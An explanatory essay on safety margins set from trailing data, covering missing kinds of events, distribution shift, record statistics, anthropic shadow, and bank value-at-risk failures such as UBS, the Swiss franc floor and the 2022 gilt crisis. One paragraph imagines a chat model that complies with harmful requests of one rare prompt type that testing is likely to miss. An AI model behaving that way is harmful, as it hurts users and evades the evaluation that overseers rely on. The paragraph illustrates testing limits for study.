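# Safety margins set from recent data when the dangerous event is not in the data

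## What is a margin set from trailing data, and when does it miss?

A safety margin, or buffer, is the distance people keep between the level at which harm begins and the level they expect, or the worst level they have seen. Engineers keep one between the load on a bridge and the load that would break it, and air traffic controllers keep one between aircraft. Builders have probably always added some extra strength for safety, but putting a number on it is fairly recent. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) follows the Oxford English Dictionary in dating the term "safety factor" to an engineering manual of 1858, and in the 1860s a German railway engineer recommended a factor of 2 for tension.

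People often set a safety margin by finding the worst value in a stretch of recent records and adding a bit to it. This is reasonable for the kinds of trouble that the records contain. But the worst trouble is usually rare, so short records tend not to contain it.

### An operator with 250 readings

Suppose the operator of a small electricity network has recorded the peak load on each of the last 250 days. The highest was 100 megawatts. She sets her limit 25% above that, at 125 megawatts, and buys equipment that can carry no more than that limit.

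Her 250 readings are a trailing window, the stretch of recent observations from which she makes her estimate. The window moves forward each day, adding the newest reading and dropping the oldest. Her margin is 25 megawatts, though Hansson would call her rule a safety factor (of 1.25), since engineers multiply by a factor and add a margin. Because she multiplies, a mild window lowers both the maximum and the margin above it. If the maximum had been 80 megawatts, her limit would have been 100 and her margin only 20.

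The operator's 250 daily readings are draws from a distribution, which gives the probability of every possible load. She never observes the distribution itself and has to estimate it from the readings. A quantile is the value that a stated share of outcomes stays below. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2013) defines the quantile $Q_\gamma$ as the value at which $G(Q_\gamma)=\gamma$, where $G(y)$ is the probability that an outcome is at most $y$. The load exceeds the 99% quantile on one day in a hundred, so two or three of her readings should lie above it, which is enough for a rough estimate. The load exceeds the 99.9% quantile on one day in a thousand, so the expected number of readings above it is only 0.25, and her window probably contains none.

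The tail of a distribution is its region of rare, extreme values, and statisticians call a tail heavy if it thins out slowly. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) illustrates the difference this makes with a sample of 1,000 people. Adding the heaviest person on the planet hardly changes the sample's total weight, but if Bill Gates is added, most of the total wealth is his. A margin of 25% over the worst value seen may be ample for body weight but is close to useless for wealth.

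The operator's rule also assumes that the past 250 days and the days to come are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them all together wouldn't change their joint probability. Taken literally, this is false for her network, because 250 days is only about eight months. A window from February to early October contains no December days, and calculating the quantiles more carefully can't supply them.

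### Three ways to reach 150

Suppose that some time after she sets the limit, the load reaches 150 and the equipment fails. That reading has at least three possible explanations, which call for different remedies. On the day she chose the limit, all three were compatible with the same 250 unremarkable numbers.

The 150 may be a rare draw from the same distribution as everything before it. Nothing about the network is new; it was a hot evening, like other hot evenings but more so. In this case the window does contain relevant information. If the same causes produce high loads and very high loads, then the rate at which readings thin out between 85 and 100 is some guide to how they thin out between 100 and 150. Extrapolation is the right sort of tool here, and extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima and of excesses over high thresholds, is its developed form. (The flood of July 2021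 on the German river Ahr gave that theory a hard test.)

The highest reading in a window is an unreliable starting point for extrapolation because it depends on luck. A second window of the same length, from the same distribution, has an even chance of a higher maximum. In work on computer models of nuclear reactors and similar devices, Pál and Makai simulated 1,000 samples of 59 values each, all from the same distribution. The sample maximums ranged from 22 to 132. An analyst who drew the sample with the lowest maximum and added 25% would have set a limit of about 28.

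The shape of the tail is also hard to estimate. Hansson describes a problem that structural engineers call distribution arbitrariness. Measurements of a material's strength often fit two standard curves about equally well, but the curves agree only in the middle and differ greatly at the ends. Taleb makes the same point about finance and adds that rarer events require more data. He estimates that checking the frequency of a once-in-1,000-days event takes about 3,000 days, and that a once-in-5,000-days event takes 15,000 or more. Even a model that fits well overall may still be wrong in the tail. *Extreme Event Aware ($\eta$-) Learning* (2025) analyses estimators that follow their data closely, and traces the gap between the true and estimated statistics mainly to the extreme region, where training data are likely to be absent.

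Now suppose instead that the 150 came on a day when a neighbouring network failed and its customers' demand arrived all at once over the connecting line. Such days were possible all along, and the window just happened to lack one. This is a missing kind: a type of event that exists in the population but not in the sample. How likely is that? If the kind has share ε of the population, a single draw misses it with probability 1−ε, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability

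$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

If one day in a thousand is dangerous, there is a 78% chance that 250 daily readings include no dangerous day, and a 97% chance that at least one occurs over the following ten years. The operator's most likely experience is therefore a clean record followed by a failure. The formula assumes that readings are independent, but dangerous days often come in runs. When they do, 250 readings are equivalent to fewer than 250 independent draws, and a clean record is even more likely.

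The same arithmetic applies at much larger scales. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chat model that usually refuses harmful requests but tends to comply when the prompt is of a rare kind that makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A developer tests the model on a million prompts. Here $n\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so there is a 99% chance that the test contains no such prompt. In use, the model then receives ten billion prompts, about a hundred of them dangerous. The chance of meeting a dangerous prompt in testing depends on the product $n\varepsilon$, so the test set would have to be a hundred times larger before the developer could expect to meet even one.

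Extrapolating from recent data does not account for a kind of event missing from that data. On the operator's network, high readings on ordinary days might become rare so quickly that a careful fit puts the worst day of the century at 112 megawatts. That could be an excellent estimate for ordinary days, but the neighbour's failure adds 50 or 60 megawatts by a different mechanism, which the spacing of the ordinary readings does not reveal. Schwarzer and Niekum show that when a sample lacks the rare kind, a forecast fitted to its highest values falls short by the amount the worst rare case exceeds the worst common one, in addition to its usual error. Replacing the fitted line with a more flexible tail model from extreme value theory can correct for a heavy tail, but the model still has, in their words, "no information about a rare component that the fit set lacks".

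Research on what statisticians call the missing mass offers a partial solution. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) illustrates the problem with an urn of coloured balls, where the missing mass is the probability that the next ball drawn has a colour not yet seen. Sample frequencies put this probability at zero, because they assign all the probability to colours already drawn. The Good–Turing estimator does better. As defined in *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011), it is the number of colours drawn exactly once divided by the total number of draws. If the operator sorts her 250 days by cause and five causes appear on only one day each, she should estimate a probability of about 5/250, or 2%, that tomorrow brings a cause she hasn't seen.

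This estimate is useful as a warning, but she needs much more. It gives the missing mass, which is the combined probability of all the unseen kinds of cause, but not how high the load would go. It also fails in the case that should worry her most. If every familiar cause has turned up many times, the estimate is zero, even when one very rare and very destructive cause remains. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator of the missing mass is reliable in all cases without assumptions about the distribution.

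The remaining explanation is that the distribution has changed. Suppose a data centre joined the network a month after the operator set her limit. Her readings were accurate and perhaps even complete, but they describe the network before the data centre joined. A change like this, between when a limit is estimated and when it is used, is called a distribution shift, and it means the past and future readings are no longer exchangeable. Prices have shifted this way, as the franc's did when the Swiss central bank gave up its cap on the currency in 2015. The abilities of AI systems may do the same if they rise in jumps from one model to the next.

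Extrapolation can do active harm here, because it gives a precise answer about the wrong distribution, and more data from the old conditions only makes the answer look firmer. Taleb's well-known turkey is in this position. A farmer feeds it for 1,000 days, each day adds to the statistical evidence of his goodwill, and the evidence is at its strongest on the evening before he kills it. (One could also call the slaughter a missing kind. But the farmer was fattening the bird towards a date, so the order of the days mattered and nobody could have shuffled them.)

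The operator can check that the old and new distributions are close overall, but this guarantees very little about the extremes, as Schwarzer and Niekum prove by construction. In their example, the old distribution has an exponential tail, scaled so that one draw in a million exceeds 13.8. In the new distribution, two draws in every million come instead from a copy of the old one shifted up by 23.8. This raises the one-in-a-million level by at least 10. Yet the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is how far probability must move on average to turn one into the other, is below 0.00005. A comparison of ordinary days would be very unlikely to detect the change.

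A bound on the tail itself would help. If the operator knows that very high loads have become at most three times as frequent as before, then the old one-in-3,000-day level is high enough to serve as the new one-in-1,000-day level, and she can go back to extrapolating from the old readings. But she has to get the factor of three from what she knows about the network and its new customers, because her data window ended before they arrived.

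Missing kinds and changed distributions shade into each other. Write $\varepsilon_0$ for the share of some dangerous kind while she was taking readings and $\varepsilon_1$ for its share afterwards. The probability that $n$ readings contain none and the next $N$ days contain at least one is then

$$(1-\varepsilon_0)^n\,[1-(1-\varepsilon_1)^N].$$

When the shares are equal, this is the case of the neighbour's failure. When $\varepsilon_0=0$, it is the case of the data centre. The first factor is then 1, so the window was certain to miss the event, no matter how long she made it.

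### The price of a wide margin

The operator cannot tell which of these she faces, but setting the limit at 300 to be safe would mean paying for the equipment, and a limit that is too cautious can also block useful activity, such as connecting the data centre. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* states that absolute safety is both unobtainable and undesirable because it would take infinite resources.

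The Texas grid keeps a reserve margin, which is the surplus of generating capacity over demand on peak days. Some observers liken it to insurance, according to the Texas Tribune. Opponents of a market that would pay generators for extra capacity warned that electricity bills would rise sharply. The consulting firm Brattle simulated the grid, including its weather, plant outages and emergency procedures, and estimated that the economically optimal reserve margin was 9–11%. At that level, the expected cost of adding a little more capacity equals the expected cost of the unmet demand it would prevent.

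During the cold of February 2021, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was out of service for over two days, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint staff report by the federal energy regulator, FERC, and the grid reliability body, NERC. That was nearly half of the grid's record winter peak of 69,871 megawatts. An 11% reserve on that peak would have been about 7,700 megawatts. One disaster does not refute a calculation of expected costs, and a reserve five times as large might well have wasted money. But the optimal reserve depends heavily on the estimated probability that a great many plants will fail together in a deep freeze, and a record of ordinary winters leaves that probability very uncertain.

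Hansson takes the engineer's side of this dispute. He imagines a ship that is practically unsinkable according to a risk analysis, so its lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. He argues that a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how many lifeboats to fit, or how much the operator should spend on megawatts that she will probably never need.

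## How much does the worst value in the sample protect?

The operator can calculate part of her risk exactly without knowing anything about the shape of the tail. She only needs to assume that her 250 readings and future readings are exchangeable, and that no two are equal.

### What the maximum guarantees

Put tomorrow's load in a list with the last 250. Under exchangeability, each of the 251 values is equally likely to be the largest, so tomorrow's load exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/251, or about 0.4%. For $n$ past values the probability is $1/(n+1)$. Longer periods work the same way. Among $n$ past and $m$ future values, the largest is equally likely to be in any position, so at least one future value exceeds the past maximum with probability

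$$\frac{m}{n+m}.$$

After 250 days, the chance of a new record is one half over the next 250 days, because the two periods are equally long, and 94% over the next ten years. These figures are the same for body weight and for wealth because they depend only on the order of the values. For the same reason, the operator can't use them to estimate how far the new record will exceed the old one.

In *Recurrence of Extreme Observations*, Wilks calculated the wait for a new record. The old maximum survives $k$ more readings with probability $n/(n+k)$, so the operator can rely on hers with 95% confidence for only $n/19$ days, or about 13. To be 95% sure of seeing a higher load, she would have to wait $19n$ days, or 13 years. The average wait is infinite because a few windows contain a maximum so high that the next record takes an extremely long time to arrive.

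Real data can behave like this. Glick points out in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* that the $i$-th value in an exchangeable series is a new high with probability $1/i$, so a 65-year series should contain 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/65 = 4.76 record highs on average. He counted the record highs and lows in 65 years of Vancouver rainfall, month by month, reading the series both forwards and backwards, and found an average of 4.77. The match is partly luck, since the forward highs alone averaged 4.17, but the theory is clearly about right. Athletes, by contrast, break records far more often than the theory predicts because they have improved over the decades.

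The operator can use this difference as a check. She should expect about six record highs in 250 readings, counting the first. If she finds fifteen, her loads are probably trending upwards, and she shouldn't rely on the figure of 1/251.

Even without a trend, 1/251 is only an average over all the windows she might have drawn, and the risk is higher after a mild one. To guard against this, she can ask how many readings she needs before the maximum probably lies above a given quantile. All $n$ independent readings fall below the quantile $Q_\gamma$ with probability $\gamma^n$. For 95% confidence that at least one lies above, she needs

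$$\gamma^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{or}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln \gamma}.$$

A sample needs 299 readings for 95% confidence that its maximum exceeds the 99% quantile, and 2,995, or more than eight years of daily readings, for the same confidence about the 99.9% quantile. With 250 readings, the confidence is 92% for the 99% quantile but only 22% for the 99.9% quantile.

According to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, this method has become popular in the nuclear industry because it is simple and suits the existing regulations. For the 95% quantile, it requires 59 values, the sample size that Pál and Makai simulated. But the maximum often lies well above the quantile. When Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested the method on the normal distribution, the maximum of 59 values exceeded the 95% quantile by 41%, and the maximum of 299 values exceeded the 99% quantile by 24%.

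The same calculation also works for a record that contains no failures at all. As with a missing kind, $n$ independent days all miss an event of daily probability $p$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 250 days without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the daily probability is about 1.2%, so the operator's record is compatible with a failure every twelve weeks. If the rate were any higher, a clean run of this length would have had less than a 5% chance, but that doesn't make a rate of 1.2% likely. To bring the bound down to one in a thousand, she needs about 3,000 clean days, which agrees with Taleb's estimate for checking an event of that rarity.

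A method can get a bound on the 99.9% quantile from 250 readings only by assuming something about the tail. Suppose a consultant offers the operator a rule that turns any 250 readings into a finite limit, and claims that for every distribution the limit lies above the 99.9% quantile with 95% confidence. The operator tries the rule on an ordinary distribution, and nearly all the limits are below 200 megawatts. She then alters the distribution so that slightly more than one day in a thousand has a load of 1,000 megawatts, which raises the 99.9% quantile to 1,000. About 78% of windows contain no such day. These look exactly like windows from the original distribution, so nearly all of them still give limits below 200, and the rule fails about 78% of the time instead of 5%.

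If the consultant makes his limits more generous, she can make the rare load even larger. Her counterexample fails only when the window is long enough to include the rare load with 95% probability. That takes 2,995 readings, and with that many, the sample maximum is already an adequate limit.

### Adding 25%

The operator doesn't rely on the bare maximum, of course. She adds 25%, and what this buys depends on the tail.

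Take an exponential tail first, with units chosen so that a load exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. If the maximum of the window is $M$, the next load exceeds it with probability $S=e^{-M}$, and exceeds $1.25M$ with probability $e^{-1.25M}=S^{1.25}$. From window to window, $S$ varies like the smallest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1. Its average is $1/(n+1)$, as before, and the average of $S^{1.25}$ is

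$$\frac{\Gamma(2.25)\,\Gamma(n+1)}{\Gamma(n+2.25)} \approx \frac{1.133}{n^{1.25}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For $n=250$ this comes to 0.113%, compared with 0.398% for the bare maximum. The buffer has cut the risk by about 70% (72%, more exactly).

Under a Pareto tail with exponent 2, which is a heavy tail, the probability of exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^2$. Raising the limit by a quarter divides this probability by $1.25^2$, whatever the maximum was. The chance that the next load exceeds the limit is therefore $0.64/(n+1)$. This is a cut of 36%, and the percentage is the same however long the window is. To get the same protection as under the exponential tail, she would need a buffer of about 87%.

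Over the next 250 days, the chance that at least one load exceeds the limit is 50% without a buffer. The 25% buffer lowers that chance to about 21% under the exponential tail, but only to about 39% under the Pareto tail.

These figures also depend on how far above zero the readings start. Suppose the network never draws less than 60 megawatts, and only the excess over 60 has an exponential tail, scaled so that the highest of 250 readings averages 100. The same 25% margin now cuts the next day's risk by about 97%, because she is also adding a quarter of the constant 60 megawatts. A rule like "a quarter above the worst" can therefore give much more protection on one network than on another, even when both have exponential tails.

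A buffer may do nothing against a kind of event missing from the data. Suppose again that the neighbour's failure brings a load of 150 megawatts on one day in a thousand, and that ordinary demand has a hard ceiling of 100, which the window has already reached. Tomorrow's load then has a 0.1% chance of exceeding 100 and the same chance of exceeding 125, so a 25% buffer doesn't reduce her risk. Any buffer below 50% leaves the risk unchanged and a 50% buffer removes it, so the right size depends entirely on a load she has never seen.

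### How long should the window be?

Everything so far favours a longer window, and if nothing ever changed, the operator should use every reading she has. But the network does change, so the older a reading is, the less well it reflects the current network.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose her readings scatter around a typical level with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the level itself wanders, moving up or down at random by about $\tau$ a day. If she estimates the current level by averaging the last $n$ readings, the variance of her error is roughly

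$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{n\tau^2}{3}.$$

Lengthening the window reduces the first term, noise, but increases the second, staleness. Their sum is smallest at $n=\sqrt{3}\,\sigma/\tau$, so with a scatter of 10 megawatts and a drift of 0.1 megawatts a day, the best window is about 173 days.

That window is best for estimating the typical level, but she cares about the extremes. If the readings are normally distributed, a 99% quantile taken directly from the sample has about 14 times the sampling variance of the average, so the best window is nearly four times as long, at about 650 days. The drift is just as fast, so she has to use much older data to get a usable estimate.

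She could avoid some of this by assuming a shape for the distribution, because she could then use every reading, not only the extreme ones, to estimate the tail. Figlewski (2003), in *Estimation Error in the Assessment of Financial Risk Exposure*, tested this approach on 10,000 years of simulated daily market returns. He made the conditions as favourable as he could. Returns were normally distributed with constant volatility, and the forecaster knew they were normal and had only to estimate the volatility, from 63 days at a time. Losses with a stated probability of 1% had a true probability of 1.17%, but losses with a stated probability of one in 2,000 were more than twice as likely as stated, because errors in the volatility estimate have a larger proportional effect further into the tail.

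According to Figlewski, five years of returns would have made the error negligible if volatility were constant. But the volatility of the S&P 500 share index, measured over a moving 63-day window, ranged from about 6% to over 33% between 1992 and 2002, and he warns that extending the sample backwards may "contaminate the calculation". When he made the simulated volatility vary a lot, he had to discount old data faster to estimate the most extreme losses well than to estimate milder ones. This is the opposite of the advice for a quantile read straight off the sample. So the best window depends on both the estimation method and how fast conditions are changing, and the operator has to estimate the speed of change from the same limited data.

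Danielsson and Zhou (2016), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, examined the method of ranking past losses and reading off a quantile, which assumes no distribution shape. Many banks use it to estimate value at risk, a quantile of trading losses. The simulated losses were independent draws from a single distribution, so old data were as relevant as new data. Even so, the errors behaved as large-sample theory predicts only with about half a century of daily data. Danielsson and Zhou describe forecasts from the smallest samples, which are often the sizes in common use, as practically random noise. The uncertainty is also lopsided, with the upper 99% confidence bound at a multiple of the forecast.

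This is compatible with the operator's 92% confidence that her maximum exceeds the 99% quantile, because that confidence doesn't limit how far above the quantile the maximum is. It may be slightly above or several times too high. Fifty years of data would narrow the range, but in an earlier version of the paper, Danielsson and Zhou (2015) note that new financial instruments and structural breaks make old data less relevant.

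### Records that only survivors can keep

The operator would still have her readings if the equipment had failed, but a bad enough natural catastrophe would have left nobody to read humanity's record of such events. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate these risks from past frequencies will therefore underestimate them. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe.

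In their simplest model, a huge volcanic eruption occurs in a given period with probability $P$, and humanity survives it with probability $Q$. Among the histories that still contain people at the end, the share with an eruption is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

With $P=0.5$ and $Q=0.1$, this is 1/11. The true probability is 5.5 times as high, and the ratio grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates when the event would certainly have killed everyone. They think the bias affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and very strong solar flares, to the extent that these estimates rely on records from Earth.

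Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that if the eruption rate is 1/2, survivors should expect to find a frequency of about 1/11. But Thomas denies that survivors who find a frequency of 1/11 should therefore believe the rate is 1/2, because they would be ignoring how unlikely they were to survive at that rate.

Suppose humanity has survived eleven periods and finds exactly one eruption in its past. With $Q$ kept at 0.1, survival through all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely at an eruption rate of 1/11 as at a rate of 1/2. Given survival, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues emphasise. Together, the two results favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1.

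The general reason is that the probability of $k$ eruptions in $n$ periods, none of them fatal, is

$$\binom{n}{k}P^k(1-P)^{n-k}Q^k.$$

The survival factor $Q^k$ does not contain $P$, so once people know how many eruptions there were, they learn nothing more about the eruption rate from having survived them all. The best-supported rate is the observed frequency $k/n$. Ćirković and colleagues have the same formula, in different letters, in their own model of repeated disasters, which seems to me to support Thomas strongly.

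The remaining dispute is about whether it matters that the survivors could not have observed their own extinction. An analogy suggests that it does, since somebody who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only big ones. Thomas replies with a Martian called Jill, who watches Earth from a safe distance and would have been there to see humanity die out. She sees the same history as Jack, who lives on Earth, and can plainly use humanity's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that Jack's evidence about the rate is the same as hers, since all he knows in addition is that he is Jack. Thomas concedes that one of his premises is contentious, because philosophers disagree about how to match degrees of belief to known chances when the number of people who ever live depends on the outcome.

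If Thomas is right, the rule of three applies to extinction in the usual way. If humanity is 200,000 years old and the natural extinction rate has been constant, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/200,000 a year, or one in 67,000. This bound covers only natural causes over that period, so it leaves out any danger people have recently created.

Ordinary survivorship bias is still a problem when somebody picks the survivors afterwards. Thomas's example is a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He would have found ten such people even if the diet were bad for the heart. If he had chosen ten young people at random and watched them all reach 100, he would have learned a lot. The operator could make the same mistake if she pooled her readings with those of other networks. She should start from a list of the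 networks that existed when the period began, because a list of those still running leaves out any that an extreme load put out of business.

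## How have margins based on recent prices held in markets?

Financial markets are a good test of trailing windows because a bank can forecast its worst likely loss every evening and check the forecast a day later. The usual forecast is value at risk, a quantile of trading losses over a fixed period. A bank with a one-day 99% value at risk of £1 million expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred.

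In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulators, proposed letting banks use these figures to calculate the capital they must hold against general market risk. According to *Filtered historical simulation Value-at-Risk models and their competitors* (Gurrola-Perez and Murphy, 2015), the requirement was three times the ten-day 99% value at risk. The factor of three is a safety factor in Hansson's sense, like the operator's 25%.

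### Replaying the last 500 days

The simplest popular method is historical simulation. A bank collects the last 500 daily changes in every price that affects its portfolio. For each of those days, it calculates what today's portfolio would gain or lose if that day's price changes happened again tomorrow.

Suppose a bank holds £6 million of shares and £4 million of bonds, and that one day 14 months ago shares fell 3% while bonds rose 0.5%. If the same price moves happened again, the bank would lose £180,000 on its shares and gain £20,000 on its bonds, for a net loss of £160,000. The bank repeats this calculation for the other 499 days, ranks the results, and takes the fifth worst as its 99% value at risk.

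Some banks use the sixth worst of 500 daily losses rather than the fifth. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy describe a typical large bank of the late 1990s using the tenth worst of 1,000, equivalent to the fifth of 500, while the formula in Danielsson and Zhou gives the sixth. The choice hardly matters, because if the days are exchangeable, tomorrow's loss exceeds the fifth worst with probability 5/501 and the sixth worst with probability 6/501. The reasoning is the same as for the operator's maximum, where the probability was 1/251.

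The method preserves how prices moved together each day. Danielsson and Zhou, who tested it on simulated losses, cite a survey in which 60% of the US banks used it. But Gurrola-Perez and Murphy point out that its loss estimate can never exceed the loss on the worst day in the window, whatever confidence level the bank chooses.

### Counting the bad days

The bank backtests its model by counting exceedances, the days on which the loss exceeded the previous evening's figure. In a year of 250 trading days, a correct 99% model has 2.5 exceedances on average. If the days are independent, a year with ten or more happens only about once in 4,000 years.

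A backtest is much better at detecting terrible models than mediocre ones. If losses exceed the figure twice as often as they should, the bank will still count four or fewer exceedances in about 44% of years, which is too few to cause alarm. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the losses, so a loss of £1.01 million and a loss of £50 million each add one.

### UBS in 2007 and 2008

The Swiss bank UBS used historical simulation with a five-year window. At the 99% level, it should have had two or three exceedances a year. It had 16 in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. Credit Suisse had seven that quarter, after two in the first half of the year. UBS's *Registration Document for the Issuance of Standard Warrants* (2009), which includes the bank's annual report, gives 29 exceedances for all of 2007 and 50 for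 2008, an average of one every five trading days.

UBS had no exceedances between the start of 1999 and the middle of 2007, when a correct model would have had about 21. If days were independent, the chance of having none would be about one in two billion. Losses come in runs, which makes a long gap less surprising, but the model's figures still look much too high for those years. All 79 of the decade's exceedances came in the last eighteen months. Averaged over the decade's roughly 2,500 days, that is a rate of 3.2% instead of 1%, which isn't terrible.

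UBS blames part of this on its five-year window, which makes value at risk slow to rise when markets become more volatile. The window can't be the full explanation, because five years contain about 1,250 trading days, so the 99% value at risk is roughly the thirteenth-worst loss. Each violent day enters the window as soon as it is over. After about a dozen of them, the value at risk of an unchanged portfolio should have reached the new level, and moves of the same size should no longer have caused losses above it. Either the moves kept getting bigger or something was missing from the model.

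In its account, UBS mentions both extreme market moves and a breakdown in the usual relationships between its positions and their hedges. Suppose a bank owns a corporate bond and buys insurance on an index of similar bonds. If its model uses a single price series for both, the gain on one cancels the loss on the other on each of the 1,250 past days, and the calculated risk is zero. In a crisis, the prices of the bond and the index can diverge, causing a loss that the simulation could not produce from any length of price history. In June 2008 UBS began to model insurance on single companies, insurance on indices and the bonds themselves in finer detail.

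The largest losses were on US housing. UBS's investment bank lost 16.7 billion Swiss francs before tax in 2007, mainly on positions related to US residential property. Its average ten-day value at risk that year was 514 million francs, and three times that is about 1.5 billion. The comparison is rough, because the loss built up over months and banks hold other capital too. But a ten-day figure is only useful if the bank can sell its positions in about ten days, and UBS could not easily sell its housing positions. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), UBS did not recognise major risks until the crisis was unfolding.

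From January 2008, UBS excluded its illiquid US mortgage positions, which had caused its largest losses, from value at risk and limited their volume directly. The 50 exceedances of 2008 therefore came from the rest of the portfolio.

### The franc on 15 January 2015

From September 2011 the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs by buying euros when necessary. On 15 January 2015 its chairman announced that the bank was ending this floor immediately (Jordan 2015). Within hours the euro fell from 1.20 francs to 0.80, then recovered to close at 1.04, according to EUobserver. *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models* (Danielsson 2015) puts the franc's rise that day at 16% and calls it almost unprecedented for a major currency.

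A window of 250 or 500 days contained only days when the floor had held. The Risk.net article *SNB's Danthine* reports that some traders and risk managers described the jump as a move of up to 300 standard deviations. If they meant the 16% move, they were assuming a daily standard deviation of about 0.05%. Under a normal distribution, the 99% value at risk would then be about 0.12% of the position, and the actual move was more than a hundred times a margin set at that level.

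Danielsson tried several standard models on the exchange rate. He used an estimation window of 1,000 days, according to the Models and Risk page of the same title (2015), which holds his data. The floor had lasted only about 850 trading days, so the window included the turbulent months before the floor. The models still forecast too little risk before the announcement.

They also forecast too much risk afterwards. A common volatility model gives the newest squared price change a weight of 6%, so one 16% day would have raised its estimate of the daily standard deviation to nearly 4%, even though the bank could not remove the same floor again. Plain historical simulation instead reacts too little. One new extreme among 1,000 days only moves the old ninth-worst loss into tenth place, so the 99% figure barely changes.

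Economists call it a peso problem when prices reflect the risk of an event that hasn't appeared in the data. The Mexican peso had a fixed rate against the dollar for more than twenty years, and for much of that time peso deposits paid higher interest than dollar deposits. The extra interest seemed like free money to anyone who looked only at the exchange rate. Investors demanded it because they thought the peso might be devalued, which happened in 1976.

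In the terms used earlier, the end of a fixed rate is a missing kind if one thinks of it as possible all along, and a distribution shift if one thinks of the new regime as a new process. Either way, a window taken while the rate is still fixed can't contain the day it ends, however likely that day is. Three years of stability were only weak evidence that the floor would survive another year. If the daily probability of abandonment was constant, 850 days without one put a 95% upper bound of about 0.35% on that probability, by the rule of three. At that upper bound, the chance of losing the floor within the next 250 days would have been nearly 60%.

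There was better evidence of the risk outside the price series. The Swiss National Bank's *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate* (2015) explains that, as the euro weakened in early January, the bank could have enforced the floor only by intervening permanently and in rapidly increasing amounts. Its purchases held the exchange rate steady, so the pressure was visible in the purchases rather than in the rate. Jean-Pierre Danthine, the bank's vice-chairman, later said it had been "absolutely certain" that the floor would end, and called it narrow-minded to say that nobody could have predicted the surge. This is a bit unfair to the traders, since knowing that a floor will end someday doesn't tell them how much margin to hold this week, but it does show that 0.05% was the wrong number to start from.

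Brokers had let clients trade on small deposits. By the close the euro had lost 13% against the franc, so a client who had put down 2% of the value of his euros and borrowed the rest would have lost more than six times his deposit. His broker would have had to recover the excess from him or pay it. Business Insider reported that such bad debts came to $225 million at FXCM, an American broker that needed emergency funding, and that Deutsche Bank, Citigroup and Barclays had combined trading losses of a reported $400 million.

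### Gilts in September 2022

Many UK pension schemes owe fixed pensions for decades, and the present value of those pensions rises when interest rates fall. To offset this, the schemes hold long-dated government bonds, called gilts, whose prices also rise when rates fall. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds let a scheme buy gilts with borrowed money, which leaves more of its own money for other investments. A rise in gilt yields endangers an LDI fund because the gilts lose value while the amount it borrowed stays the same.

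People in this market therefore express a fund's buffer as the yield rise it can absorb. Suppose a fund holds £300 million of gilts, bought with £100 million of its own money and £200 million of borrowing, and that the gilts lose about 20% of their value for each percentage point that yields rise. A rise of about 1.67 percentage points, or 167 basis points, would wipe out the fund's own money. The fund would be in trouble long before that. After a rise of 50 basis points, it would lose £30 million and have £270 million of gilts backed by £70 million of its own money. To restore the original three-to-one ratio of gilts to its own money, it would have to sell £60 million of gilts or ask its pension schemes for cash.

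In late September 2022, after the government announced large unfunded tax cuts, yields on 30-year gilts rose by more than 35 basis points on each of two days. The biggest daily rise in data going back to 2000 had been 29 basis points, according to the Bank of England's *Bank staff paper* (2023). Adding 25% to that record, as the operator's rule does, gives a limit of about 36, which might almost have been enough for either day alone. The rule would have failed badly over four days, because the four-day rise was more than twice the previous record, set during the rush for cash in March 2020, and more than three times any other move in the data.

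The longer period mattered because funds needed time to collect money. Pooled funds, which serve many small pension schemes, were especially slow. Funds that couldn't raise collateral in time had to sell gilts when there were few buyers, which threatened to push prices down further and force more sales. On 28 September the Bank of England temporarily began buying gilts, which gave the funds time to reduce their borrowing.

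### Margins that rise at the wrong time

This sort of loop is called procyclicality. A margin is procyclical if it falls in calm markets and rises in a crisis, as margins set from recent prices tend to do. The effect is clearest at a clearing house, which stands between the buyers and sellers of derivatives and takes a deposit from each to cover possible losses.

Suppose in a calm year the clearing house asks for 2% of the value of each position, so a fund with £10 million to deposit can hold £500 million. Volatility then triples and the requirement rises to 6%. The £10 million now supports only £167 million, so the fund must deposit another £20 million or sell £333 million of its holdings. If prices have also fallen by 1%, the fund has lost £5 million. Its remaining £5 million supports only £83 million, so without new money it has to sell about £412 million. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy note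 that clearing houses often make these margin calls daily and expect the money the next morning.

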